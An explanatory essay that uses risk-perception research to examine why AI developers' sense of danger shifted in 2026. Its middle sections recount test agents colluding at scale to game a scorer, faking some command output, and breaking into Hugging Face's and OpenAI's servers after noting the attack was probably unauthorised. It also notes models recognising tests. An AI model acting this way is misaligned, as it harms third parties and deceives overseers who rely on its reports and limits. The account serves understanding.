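# Why AI developers' felt sense of risk shifts with hands-on experience

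## What is the difference between knowing a risk and feeling it?

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the break-in by the company's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". His remark concerns felt risk, which is the worry, fear or unease a person has about a danger. Judged risk is the probability or severity a person estimates when asked. Both are part of risk perception, which is distinct from how large the hazard is. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) makes much the same distinction between "risk as feelings", which is fast and instinctive, and "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and scientific deliberation.

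Flying is the everyday example. A nervous passenger can know that the drive to the airport was the more dangerous part of the trip, say so if asked, and still grip the armrest at take-off. Something similar shows up in surveys. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, had 33 Americans judge the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, giving the least risky a 10 and the others numbers in proportion. Motor vehicles came out at 50 and commercial aviation at 34. Those 33 people and 42 others also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each risk was one that people can think about calmly or one they dread in the gut. Here the order flipped: 4.49 for aviation, 2.56 for motor vehicles. (The question was about what people in general dread, so it catches a belief about felt risk and not the respondents' own fear.)

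Most of the evidence for the distinction comes from studies in which students, club members and online volunteers judged hazards such as cars, pesticides and electric shocks. None of these studies sampled AI developers, so any conclusions about developers are extrapolated from other hazards.

### Two dimensions behind many ratings

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using economic data to work out how much risk a society accepts in return for a benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs asked people instead. Their 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, began the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on set characteristics and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

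The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon. They assessed 30 items, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some judged each item's benefit to society, and others judged its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the current level of risk was acceptable and rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber reused the list in August 2013 with nearly the same wording. Their averages for three of the items illustrate what the scales measure.

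| Characteristic, with the ends of its scale | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 3.04 | 2.88 | 5.08 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 2.23 | 2.36 | 4.39 |
| Known precisely (1) to not known (7) by those exposed | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.59 |
| Known precisely (1) to not known (7) by science | 2.15 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) by personal skill | 4.41 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
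| New (1) to old (7) | 5.70 | 5.47 | 3.73 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 4.10 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| Calmly accepted (1) to dreaded (7) | 2.56 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
| Mishap certain not to kill (1) to certain to kill (7) | 4.68 | 5.57 | 5.71 |

Cars and airliners get nearly the same ratings for voluntariness, delay of harm, newness and scientific knowledge. They differ in their ratings for control, the number of people killed at once, and dread.

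Many of the nine ratings overlap. Across the 30 items in 2013, risks that seemed poorly known to the people exposed also seemed poorly known to science, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Dreaded risks also seemed likely to kill, with a correlation of 0.75. Factor analysis uses this overlap. The analyst averages the ratings over all participants to get a grid of 30 items by nine characteristics, and correlates every characteristic with every other. The analyst then computes a new score for each item, a weighted sum of its nine ratings, with the weights set so that the score captures as much of the variation in the grid as possible. A second score, uncorrelated with the first, captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

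Once the analyst has standardised the ratings, each of the nine characteristics contributes one unit of variance. A characteristic's "loading" is its correlation with the new score, and the squared loadings add up to the number of units the score accounts for. In the 1978 data, one score accounted for 5.30 units (59%) and the other for 1.91 (21%), so two scores per hazard captured about 80% of the variance in the nine ratings.

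In 1978, the larger factor mainly reflected involuntariness, newness and lack of knowledge, and the smaller one mainly reflected likelihood of death. The researchers called them "technological risk" and "severity". The dread rating loaded almost equally on both, at 0.67 and 0.60. The two dimensions researchers use now, dread and unknown risk, emerged in subsequent studies and fit the later data better. Dread covers hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and frightening. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. By 2013, the dread rating loaded 0.90 on the dread factor and only −0.20 on the unknown risk factor.

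Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* mapped 81 hazards on the two dimensions, with dread increasing from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents are near the top right, high on both. Bicycles are at the lower left because their risks are familiar and not dreaded. Microwave ovens are at the upper left because people thought the risk was obscure but did not dread it much.

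A hazard's rating on unknown risk can change while its dread rating stays high. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power fell from an outlier on unknown risk to tenth among the 30 items, yet in 2013 it still had the highest dread rating. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for more than a rough comparison. If the shift is real, several decades of learning about reactors made their risks seem better known without removing the dread.

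Dread is also correlated with judged risk, at least among laypeople. *Rating the Risks*, a follow-up to the 1978 study, compared three lay groups with a group of experts. The experts' judgements of risk tracked annual deaths so closely that the researchers inferred the experts were treating the two as the same thing. Those judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. Lay judgements tracked deaths only moderately. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one, predicted the judgements of two of the lay groups almost perfectly.

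The public felt the risk, but they also estimated it, as the experts did. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one. That estimate may have been a bad one (the Reactor Safety Study of the time put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths), but anyone who holds it has a reason for dread. The ratings therefore show that hazards people dread more are also judged riskier, but not whether dread raises judged risk or judged risk raises dread.

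### Why feelings part from estimates

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, took a position on that question. Most theories of choice had treated emotion as a by-product: a person estimates how bad and how likely each outcome is, combines the estimates, and acts. In expected utility theory, the standard version, the value of an option is the probability of each outcome times its utility, summed over the outcomes:

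EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Under this rule, cutting the probability of a harm tenfold is worth as much as cutting its disutility tenfold. Theories that included emotion considered anticipated emotion, such as the regret a person expects to feel if a bet goes wrong. Loewenstein and colleagues focused on anticipatory emotion, the fear or dread a person feels while deciding. They argued that this feeling responds to different factors than the person's estimate of the risk does, and that when the two conflict, the feeling often determines what the person does.

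Knowing a risk and feeling it differ most in how they respond to probability. A mental image of a plane crash looks the same at odds of one in ten thousand and one in ten million, so if fear comes from the image, it will hardly change with the odds. In several laboratory studies, people sat through a countdown to a possible electric shock while researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Arousal rose with the strength of the shock but not with its probability, as long as the stated probability was above zero.

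Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee got a comparable result with money. They asked people the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock. As the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the price people would pay to avoid the loss rose from $1 to $18, roughly in line with the expected loss. The price to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. The study measured stated prices, not fear, so the role of feeling is an inference. Elke Weber and Hsee asked about worry directly. They found that the prices people offered for risky investments changed reliably with the probabilities, but reported worry did not. A significant result for price and a non-significant one for worry are weak evidence that the two respond differently, though the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reported a similar difference between worry and judged risk in 1998.

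Vividness can change how a risk feels without giving any reason to change the estimate. In one study, people were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes". All possible causes include terrorism, so no set of probabilities can justify that preference. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute it to the image that the word "terrorist" brings to mind. They also list nearness in time as a factor that affects how a risk feels. An operation may carry the same chance of death whether it is tomorrow morning or six months away, but few patients feel the same about both.

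Feeling can override judgement, as in many people with phobias, who know there is little to fear but stay away anyway. Someone who has known a danger for years only as an argument is closer to the reverse case, judgement without feeling. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a turn but had occasional losses large enough to make them lose money overall, and the other two paid $50. Healthy players and patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex both avoided the $100 decks after a loss, but the patients went back sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Skin conductance changed just before a risky draw in healthy players but not in the patients. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the injuries may have impaired more than fear, so the missing feeling is only a likely cause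 of the bad draws.

There is less evidence from healthy people. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine learning that their taxi driver was drunk, and to rate how worried they would be and how likely they would be to get out and walk five miles. The students answered for themselves and then for the average student. Those who rated their own worry further above the average student's also tended to rate their own likelihood of getting out further above the average student's, with a correlation of 0.58. This fits the theory, but the students only imagined the situation.

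### The affect heuristic

A feeling milder and less specific than fear, the sense that a thing is good or bad overall, can also shape people's estimates of its risk, and the experimental evidence for this is better. Judging a thing's risks and benefits from this overall feeling is called the affect heuristic. In reality, risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies rarely tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless. But when people rate risks and benefits, they often give lower risk ratings to things they consider more beneficial. They tend to see vaccines and antibiotics as beneficial and therefore safe, and cigarettes and food additives as risky and therefore of little use.

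In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic linked this inverse relationship to whether people liked or disliked an activity. People who liked it tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. But participants asked about risk might instead have worked out a net balance of good and bad and reported that, with no feeling involved.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reasoned that time pressure should weaken the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit if it came from careful weighing, and strengthen it if it came from a quick feeling. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half could take as long as they liked. The others had a 5.2-second countdown for each item, after which the computer beeped until they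 answered. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students, averaged over the items, was −0.12 without the countdown and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it was 0.07 without the countdown and −0.71 with it. The inverse link was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

The time pressure was mild. Hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating and the others about 5.5, so the argument depends on a difference of about one second. When the researchers correlated the ratings within each student, the difference between the groups was smaller (−0.45 versus −0.33) and only bordered on statistical significance.

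A separate experiment tested the cause more directly. American students rated a technology's risks and benefits before and after reading a short text that mentioned only one of the two. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its judged risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the judged benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, though it contained nothing about benefits. In 2021 a replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies, in two studies with adequate samples and a stricter analysis.

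The inverse pattern does not always appear. Neither the 1978 study nor its 2013 repeat found a reliable relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across the 30 items. In both studies, different people rated the risks and the benefits, so one person's liking for an item could not push the two ratings in opposite directions. The choice of hazards may also matter. In the Australian data, the two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, account for part of the overall correlation.

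### What averages hide

Much of this evidence consists of group averages, and Sjöberg's main criticism of the psychometric paradigm is that averages make it seem to explain more than it does. An analysis of mean ratings shows how well the dimensions describe an average respondent, who may not resemble anyone in the sample.

Averaging people's ratings can by itself strengthen the correlation between dread and risk. Suppose a quarter of the variation in each person's dread ratings, and a quarter in their risk ratings, reflects views that everyone shares, and that these shared parts correlate at 0.9. Suppose the rest is personal and unrelated between the two scales. Within a single person, dread and risk then correlate at about 0.23 (0.9 × 0.25). When the ratings of 75 such people are averaged, the personal parts nearly cancel, so the correlation rises to about 0.87 even though no individual's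 ratings have changed.

Real data show a similar pattern. Among Finucane and colleagues' students who were not under time pressure, the correlation between mean risk and benefit ratings was −0.62, with the two extreme items excluded. For individual students, the correlation averaged −0.33 and ranged from −0.73 to +0.30. The experiment with the short texts shows the same gap between group and individual results. Its twelve group averages correlated at −0.75, but even when a text had shifted a student's view of the attribute it described, the student's other judgement moved as predicted only 45% of the time.

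Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaged data probably make people's judgements look more consistent than they are. Agreement among their own participants was modest, with eight of the nine characteristics scoring between 0.24 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They defend the method because it gives a broad view of many hazards on many characteristics at once. A fuller defence is that the paradigm was meant to explain why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do, and averaging across people is a sensible way to study a question about hazards. The averages are also stable. The 2013 ranking of the 30 items by judged risk correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, which came from a quite different group of Americans, and chance disagreement would not produce such a high correlation.

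The reply is a good one about differences between hazards, but it amounts to conceding Sjöberg's point about differences between people. Dread and unknown risk may help explain why a certain kind of event tends to alarm AI developers, but they do little to explain why the same event alarmed one developer and not a colleague.

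## What have AI developers said made the danger feel real?

Developers' own accounts are the most direct evidence of which experiences alarm them, but the sample is self-selected, since researchers who were unmoved by an incident have little reason to post about it. Few speakers distinguish felt risk from judged risk as plainly as Altman did with the word "viscerally", and several of the best-known statements give an estimate of the risk rather than describe a feeling.

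### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The language models that Google and OpenAI had recently trained on much more data had changed his mind. He had considered such systems inferior to the brain, but came to suspect that they were better in some respects.

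Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take a few years or decades.

Hinton and Bengio both revised their forecasts because of what AI could do, and neither pointed to a model that had done harm. They described their feelings elsewhere in their interviews. Hinton told the *Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost".

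### The Hugging Face incident

By 2026, developers could also react to things that models had done. On 8 July, OpenAI started a round of tests called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that work through a task on their own by running commands) try to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss with each other were among those 198.

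One agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They quickly found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they set out to fool it. Hundreds took on parts of this work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

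The search for clues about the scorer led agents to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the afternoon of 11 July agents were running commands on the company's servers. About 700 took part. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. One agent paused over whether it was authorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got its flag.

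Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, flagged it. Its staff shut the attackers out and reported them to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

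OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May an internal team saw agents posting on a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal server on 4 July, the leaders of the security response did not know about the board. Their staff unintentionally erased it when they rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed.

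OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. In July, OpenAI (2026) had described models going to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, corrects that account of the motive. The three found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

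About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked command output, all of it small in scale. When agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to trick the automated scorer, not people. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

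### Altman's reaction

Altman already knew the argument in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and he criticised an open letter calling for a pause for missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

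Altman discussed the break-in for about three minutes on the podcast Invest Like The Best. *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* (Park, 2026) quotes him calling it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident". In that conversation, he spoke of feeling a security incident "very viscerally" for the first time. He also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities.

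Altman's remark compared the break-in with other security incidents, and he did not say that AI had never frightened him before. In the same conversation he called a lot of the talk about safety well-founded, but attributed a lot of it to people who want to concentrate power, perhaps without fully realising it. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published in September, he said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would probably set OpenAI's pace from then on. A month later, according to Wheatley's *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (2026), he said that people who want AI must accept that some bad things will happen. So the incident seems to have changed his view of how fast OpenAI should move, but not his view that it should continue.

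### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies (the ones that train the most capable models) published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Their main concern was AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

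A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, which makes the Claude models | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

By the next day, the total had passed 1,200 signatures. Signing is only weak evidence that someone was afraid. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while stating that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Signing also doesn't show that employees disagreed with their companies, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

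The 70 public comments are more informative, though most make general arguments. About a quarter mention competition between companies or countries, and several draw comparisons with nuclear fission, seat belts or the treaty that protected the ozone layer. Only one, by Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentions the Hugging Face break-in.

By a generous count, eight of the 70 mention something the writer had seen or been surprised by. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade and kept updating predictions, but still found every few months that the technology was advancing faster than expected. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than Kaufmann had thought even a year earlier, and was "personally quite scared".

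In two other comments, Anthropic employees describe how their own jobs have changed. A year earlier, Alex Cloud wrote code and used Claude for suggestions and answers. Cloud now writes no code and gives Claude high-level instructions for experiments, which Claude runs. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. Joseph wrote that the models do more of the team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments.

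These first-hand comments are milder than some others. Joseph concluded only that the ability to slow down seemed "prudent", and Cloud was optimistic that a solution exists. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, used the harshest wording, calling the industry's course "insane and suicidal". She argued from three premises: companies are trying to build things smarter than people, the models are already smarter by many measures, and nobody knows how to keep them under control.

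Only a few commenters wrote plainly that they were afraid. Kaufmann linked the fear to the pace of progress. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown, and an anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified by how unprepared society was. The commenters were all writing to support a policy, and nobody had asked them what changed their minds, so some may have had experiences they didn't mention. Even so, if the Hugging Face break-in mainly frightened most of the signatories, it is odd that only one of the 70 mentioned it.

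### Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that the whistleblower's breaking point was the combination of models that were getting harder to monitor and growing pressure to win. He said that models recognising when someone is testing them had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought the summer's cyber incidents had made the danger evident. OpenAI had announced break-ins by its models, and Anthropic announced break-ins by its own about a week later. His resignation post, quoted in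 Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, gave what he heard from colleagues as a further reason. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, a colleague, agreed and said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

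Hubinger's reply, though forceful, describes a judged risk. He named no event that had changed his mind, and he had been publishing since 2019 on how trained models might acquire goals of their own. He had not stated the estimate so bluntly in public before.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, did report a change. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), dated 9 September, he wrote that "I now believe" there is a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, citing the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. In April 2023 he had published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover, with no deadline. By November 2026, in a lecture quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), he was giving "maybe 20 percent" to misaligned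 AI disrupting normal life within a year, by killing or enslaving people or through collateral damage. The two figures cover different outcomes, but the second is far more urgent. In the same lecture, he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" to people who had been following closely (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

### The "Personal Statement on AI Risk"

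*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an undated document by an OpenAI researcher, discusses the rogue agents of 2026 and gives the fullest account of a change of mind. The researcher describes a career that includes probabilistic programming at MIT, early work on the Lean theorem prover at Microsoft and a Stanford doctorate on neural networks that learn to reason. Daniel Selsam's career matches this description, but that is only circumstantial evidence that he wrote the document.

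One AI developer had always believed that some computational processes, once started, would steer the world beyond human control, but had not expected language models to be among them. Earlier AI methods had seemed mysterious until researchers understood them, and then became ordinary, harmless tools. Language models looked likely to follow the same pattern, since they needed enormous amounts of data and learned only superficially after training.

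The author still sees those limitations but no longer thinks they reduce the danger much. Models have become so aware of their situation that tests reveal less and less about how they would behave if nobody were watching. The agent swarms were "one striking piece of evidence". The hosts of a TechCrunch podcast thought sloppy security was as much to blame for the Hugging Face break-in as the model, and the author agrees that basic precautions could have prevented such attacks. But the author argues that even someone who knew about every lapse beforehand would not have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for a collective. If models ever become able to act without human constraints, the author now expects them to "probably do something extreme and destroy humanity in the process".

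### What set off the alarm

Surprise at what models can do is the oldest and most common trigger in these accounts. Hinton, Bengio, Rahtz, Chan, Kaufmann and Christiano all describe some form of it. Cloud and Joseph watched models take over their own work. Altman, Smith, Coxon and the *Personal Statement* point to models misbehaving. Only Coxon also cites his colleagues' fear.

Only some of these accounts describe hands-on experience. Cloud saw the change in day-to-day work, and so did Coxon when models recognised their tests. Almost everyone else, including Smith, who works for a different company, heard about the Hugging Face break-in second-hand. Even OpenAI's staff worked out what had happened only about a week after the agents got in, so Altman was reacting to what he had been told about his own company's models. If the incident made the danger feel real to him, his responsibility for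 it, or the fact that it had actually happened, may have mattered more than his closeness to it.

The triggers are also evidence of different things. A model that writes all of a researcher's code shows how quickly AI research might speed up, but not that the model is hard to control. The break-in is direct evidence about control. Colleagues' fear is evidence only to the extent that they have seen something themselves.

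### Is it marketing?

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising. Claiming that a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, and fear might bring regulation that protects the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. Altman himself has accused some people of using safety to concentrate power.

Coxon answered that he had given up his Anthropic shares. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain from hype that raised valuations across the industry, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise its share price.

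That reply covers only Coxon. Hubinger, Altman and the signatories kept their jobs, and a statement that OpenAI helped to word is the kind of testimony a marketing theory predicts. The break-in fits the theory badly, because OpenAI had to admit that another company caught its agents before OpenAI did. Some evidence also suggests that people inside the companies talk the same way in private. Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of them over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But those conversations were with journalists, so they are weaker evidence than what Coxon says he heard from colleagues.

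Wilkins also doubts Christiano's sincerity on the grounds that someone who truly expected disaster would not sit on OpenAI's board. But Christiano said he joined because he could help reduce the risk, and many signatories believe that a company that stops alone will lose its place to a less careful rival. People who hold those beliefs could be very frightened and still go to work, so staying in the job is weak evidence of whether someone is afraid.

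Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the fear is sincere and attributes it to ideology. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the hazard is limited to agents that run for days with hacking tools, few restrictions and no supervision. He suspects that companies keep building them because their leaders expect superintelligent AI to save the world or destroy it. If he is right, the developers' beliefs came first and their experiences only confirmed them. That would help explain why Hubinger could give a probability without naming an event. It explains the *Personal Statement* less well, because its author shared the general worry for years but exempted language models from it.

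### Does alarm spread by itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how repetition can strengthen and spread a belief about risk, a process they called an availability cascade. When one person voices a fear, others find it more plausible because each repetition makes it easier to call to mind. Some then repeat it to stay in good standing with their peers. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one.

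*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces the alarm of September 2026 from Coxon's post to Hubinger's reply and, days later, an essay by Amodei. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg finds little new in Coxon's argument and attributes the response to timing, since the public was already angry about data centres and ready to listen.

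Among developers, alarm may be double counted. Suppose two researchers see something alarming and eight colleagues become alarmed because those two did. A newcomer who talks to all ten will meet ten frightened people, though only two of them observed anything alarming themselves. Coxon's report of private fear could have this problem, and so could any count of signatures. Some signatories even wanted concern to spread this way. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that a slowdown would become possible once everyone could see that everyone else wanted one.

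A cascade cannot easily explain the details, however. Cloud no longer writes code, and talk among colleagues would not have caused that. Rahtz, Chan, Cloud, Joseph and Kaufmann also made their comments six weeks before Coxon's post, though news of the break-in and each other's views could have influenced all five. Coxon's account suggests that reputational pressure worked in the opposite direction, with senior people sounding calmer in public than in private. The objection therefore seriously weakens the size of the alarm as evidence, but weakens the specific observations much less.

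### Do people remember their earlier views correctly?

When people describe how an experience changed their minds, they usually rely on memory for what they thought before. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported an experiment in which students rated their study skills and then either took a course to improve them or went on a waiting list. The course did not raise grades. Yet when the students later tried to recall their original ratings, those who had taken it remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. People who expect an experience to have changed them may misremember their past in a way that makes it seem to have done so. The study involved students, not AI developers, but a researcher who has just had a frightening experience could easily make the same mistake and remember being calmer beforehand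 than they were.

Some of these accounts can be checked against earlier written records. Altman's 2015 post confirms that he had stated the danger long before he described feeling it, and Christiano's 2023 estimate can be compared with his newer one. Chan's repeated surprises, Kaufmann's expectations of a year ago and the earlier optimism in the *Personal Statement* come from memory. The written records are of opinions and probabilities. To show that felt risk had risen, someone would need to have rated their worry before July 2026 and again afterwards, and none of these accounts includes such a rating.

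## Do surveys show that people closer to AI are more worried?

Surveys reach a broader group than the developers who choose to describe their alarm in public, and they do not show worry rising steadily with closeness to AI. Academic AI researchers generally see less risk than the public does, while the few who work on AI safety see much more than their colleagues. The published averages do not separate out the staff who train the most capable models.

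The word "expert" hides these differences because it can refer to an academic who publishes on AI, an engineer who builds products on another company's model, or an employee of a frontier AI company who trains models. Academics and product engineers mostly work with public models, while frontier staff also see models their company has not released.

### Academics and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic experts and 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 according to the abstract) to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The researchers converted the six-point ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

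| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk to the respondent personally | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value, from negative to positive | −4.0 | −19.7 |

To see how people combine risk and benefit, the researchers fitted an equation to each group. It predicts a person's overall verdict on AI from their average risk and benefit ratings:

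Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one sees 10 points more risk, the equation predicts a verdict 3.6 points lower for that person. Between two experts, the predicted difference is only about 2 points. Benefit counts for about three times as much as risk among experts, and about twice as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make risk matter less to experts.

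However, the difference in how experts and the public weigh risk and benefit explains hardly any of the gap in their overall verdicts. Experts are more positive about AI because they see less risk and more benefit in it. Putting their average ratings into the public's equation changes their verdict from −4 to close to 0, and putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation leaves the public's verdict at about −20.

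Risk and benefit ratings were also less negatively correlated among experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Experts may have relied less on a general liking or dislike of AI (the affect heuristic) and more on separate judgements of risk and benefit, though nobody tested the cause. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which Luye Bao and two colleagues found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

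Experts saw more risk than the public did in some cases. They rated the personal risk higher for an AI that knows everything about them (74 for experts, 61 for the public), divides society (58 against 47) or can recreate itself (60 against 52). But they thought it far less likely that AI would destroy humanity (−76 against −20) or escape human control (−24 against 18). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so comparisons on individual statements are rough.

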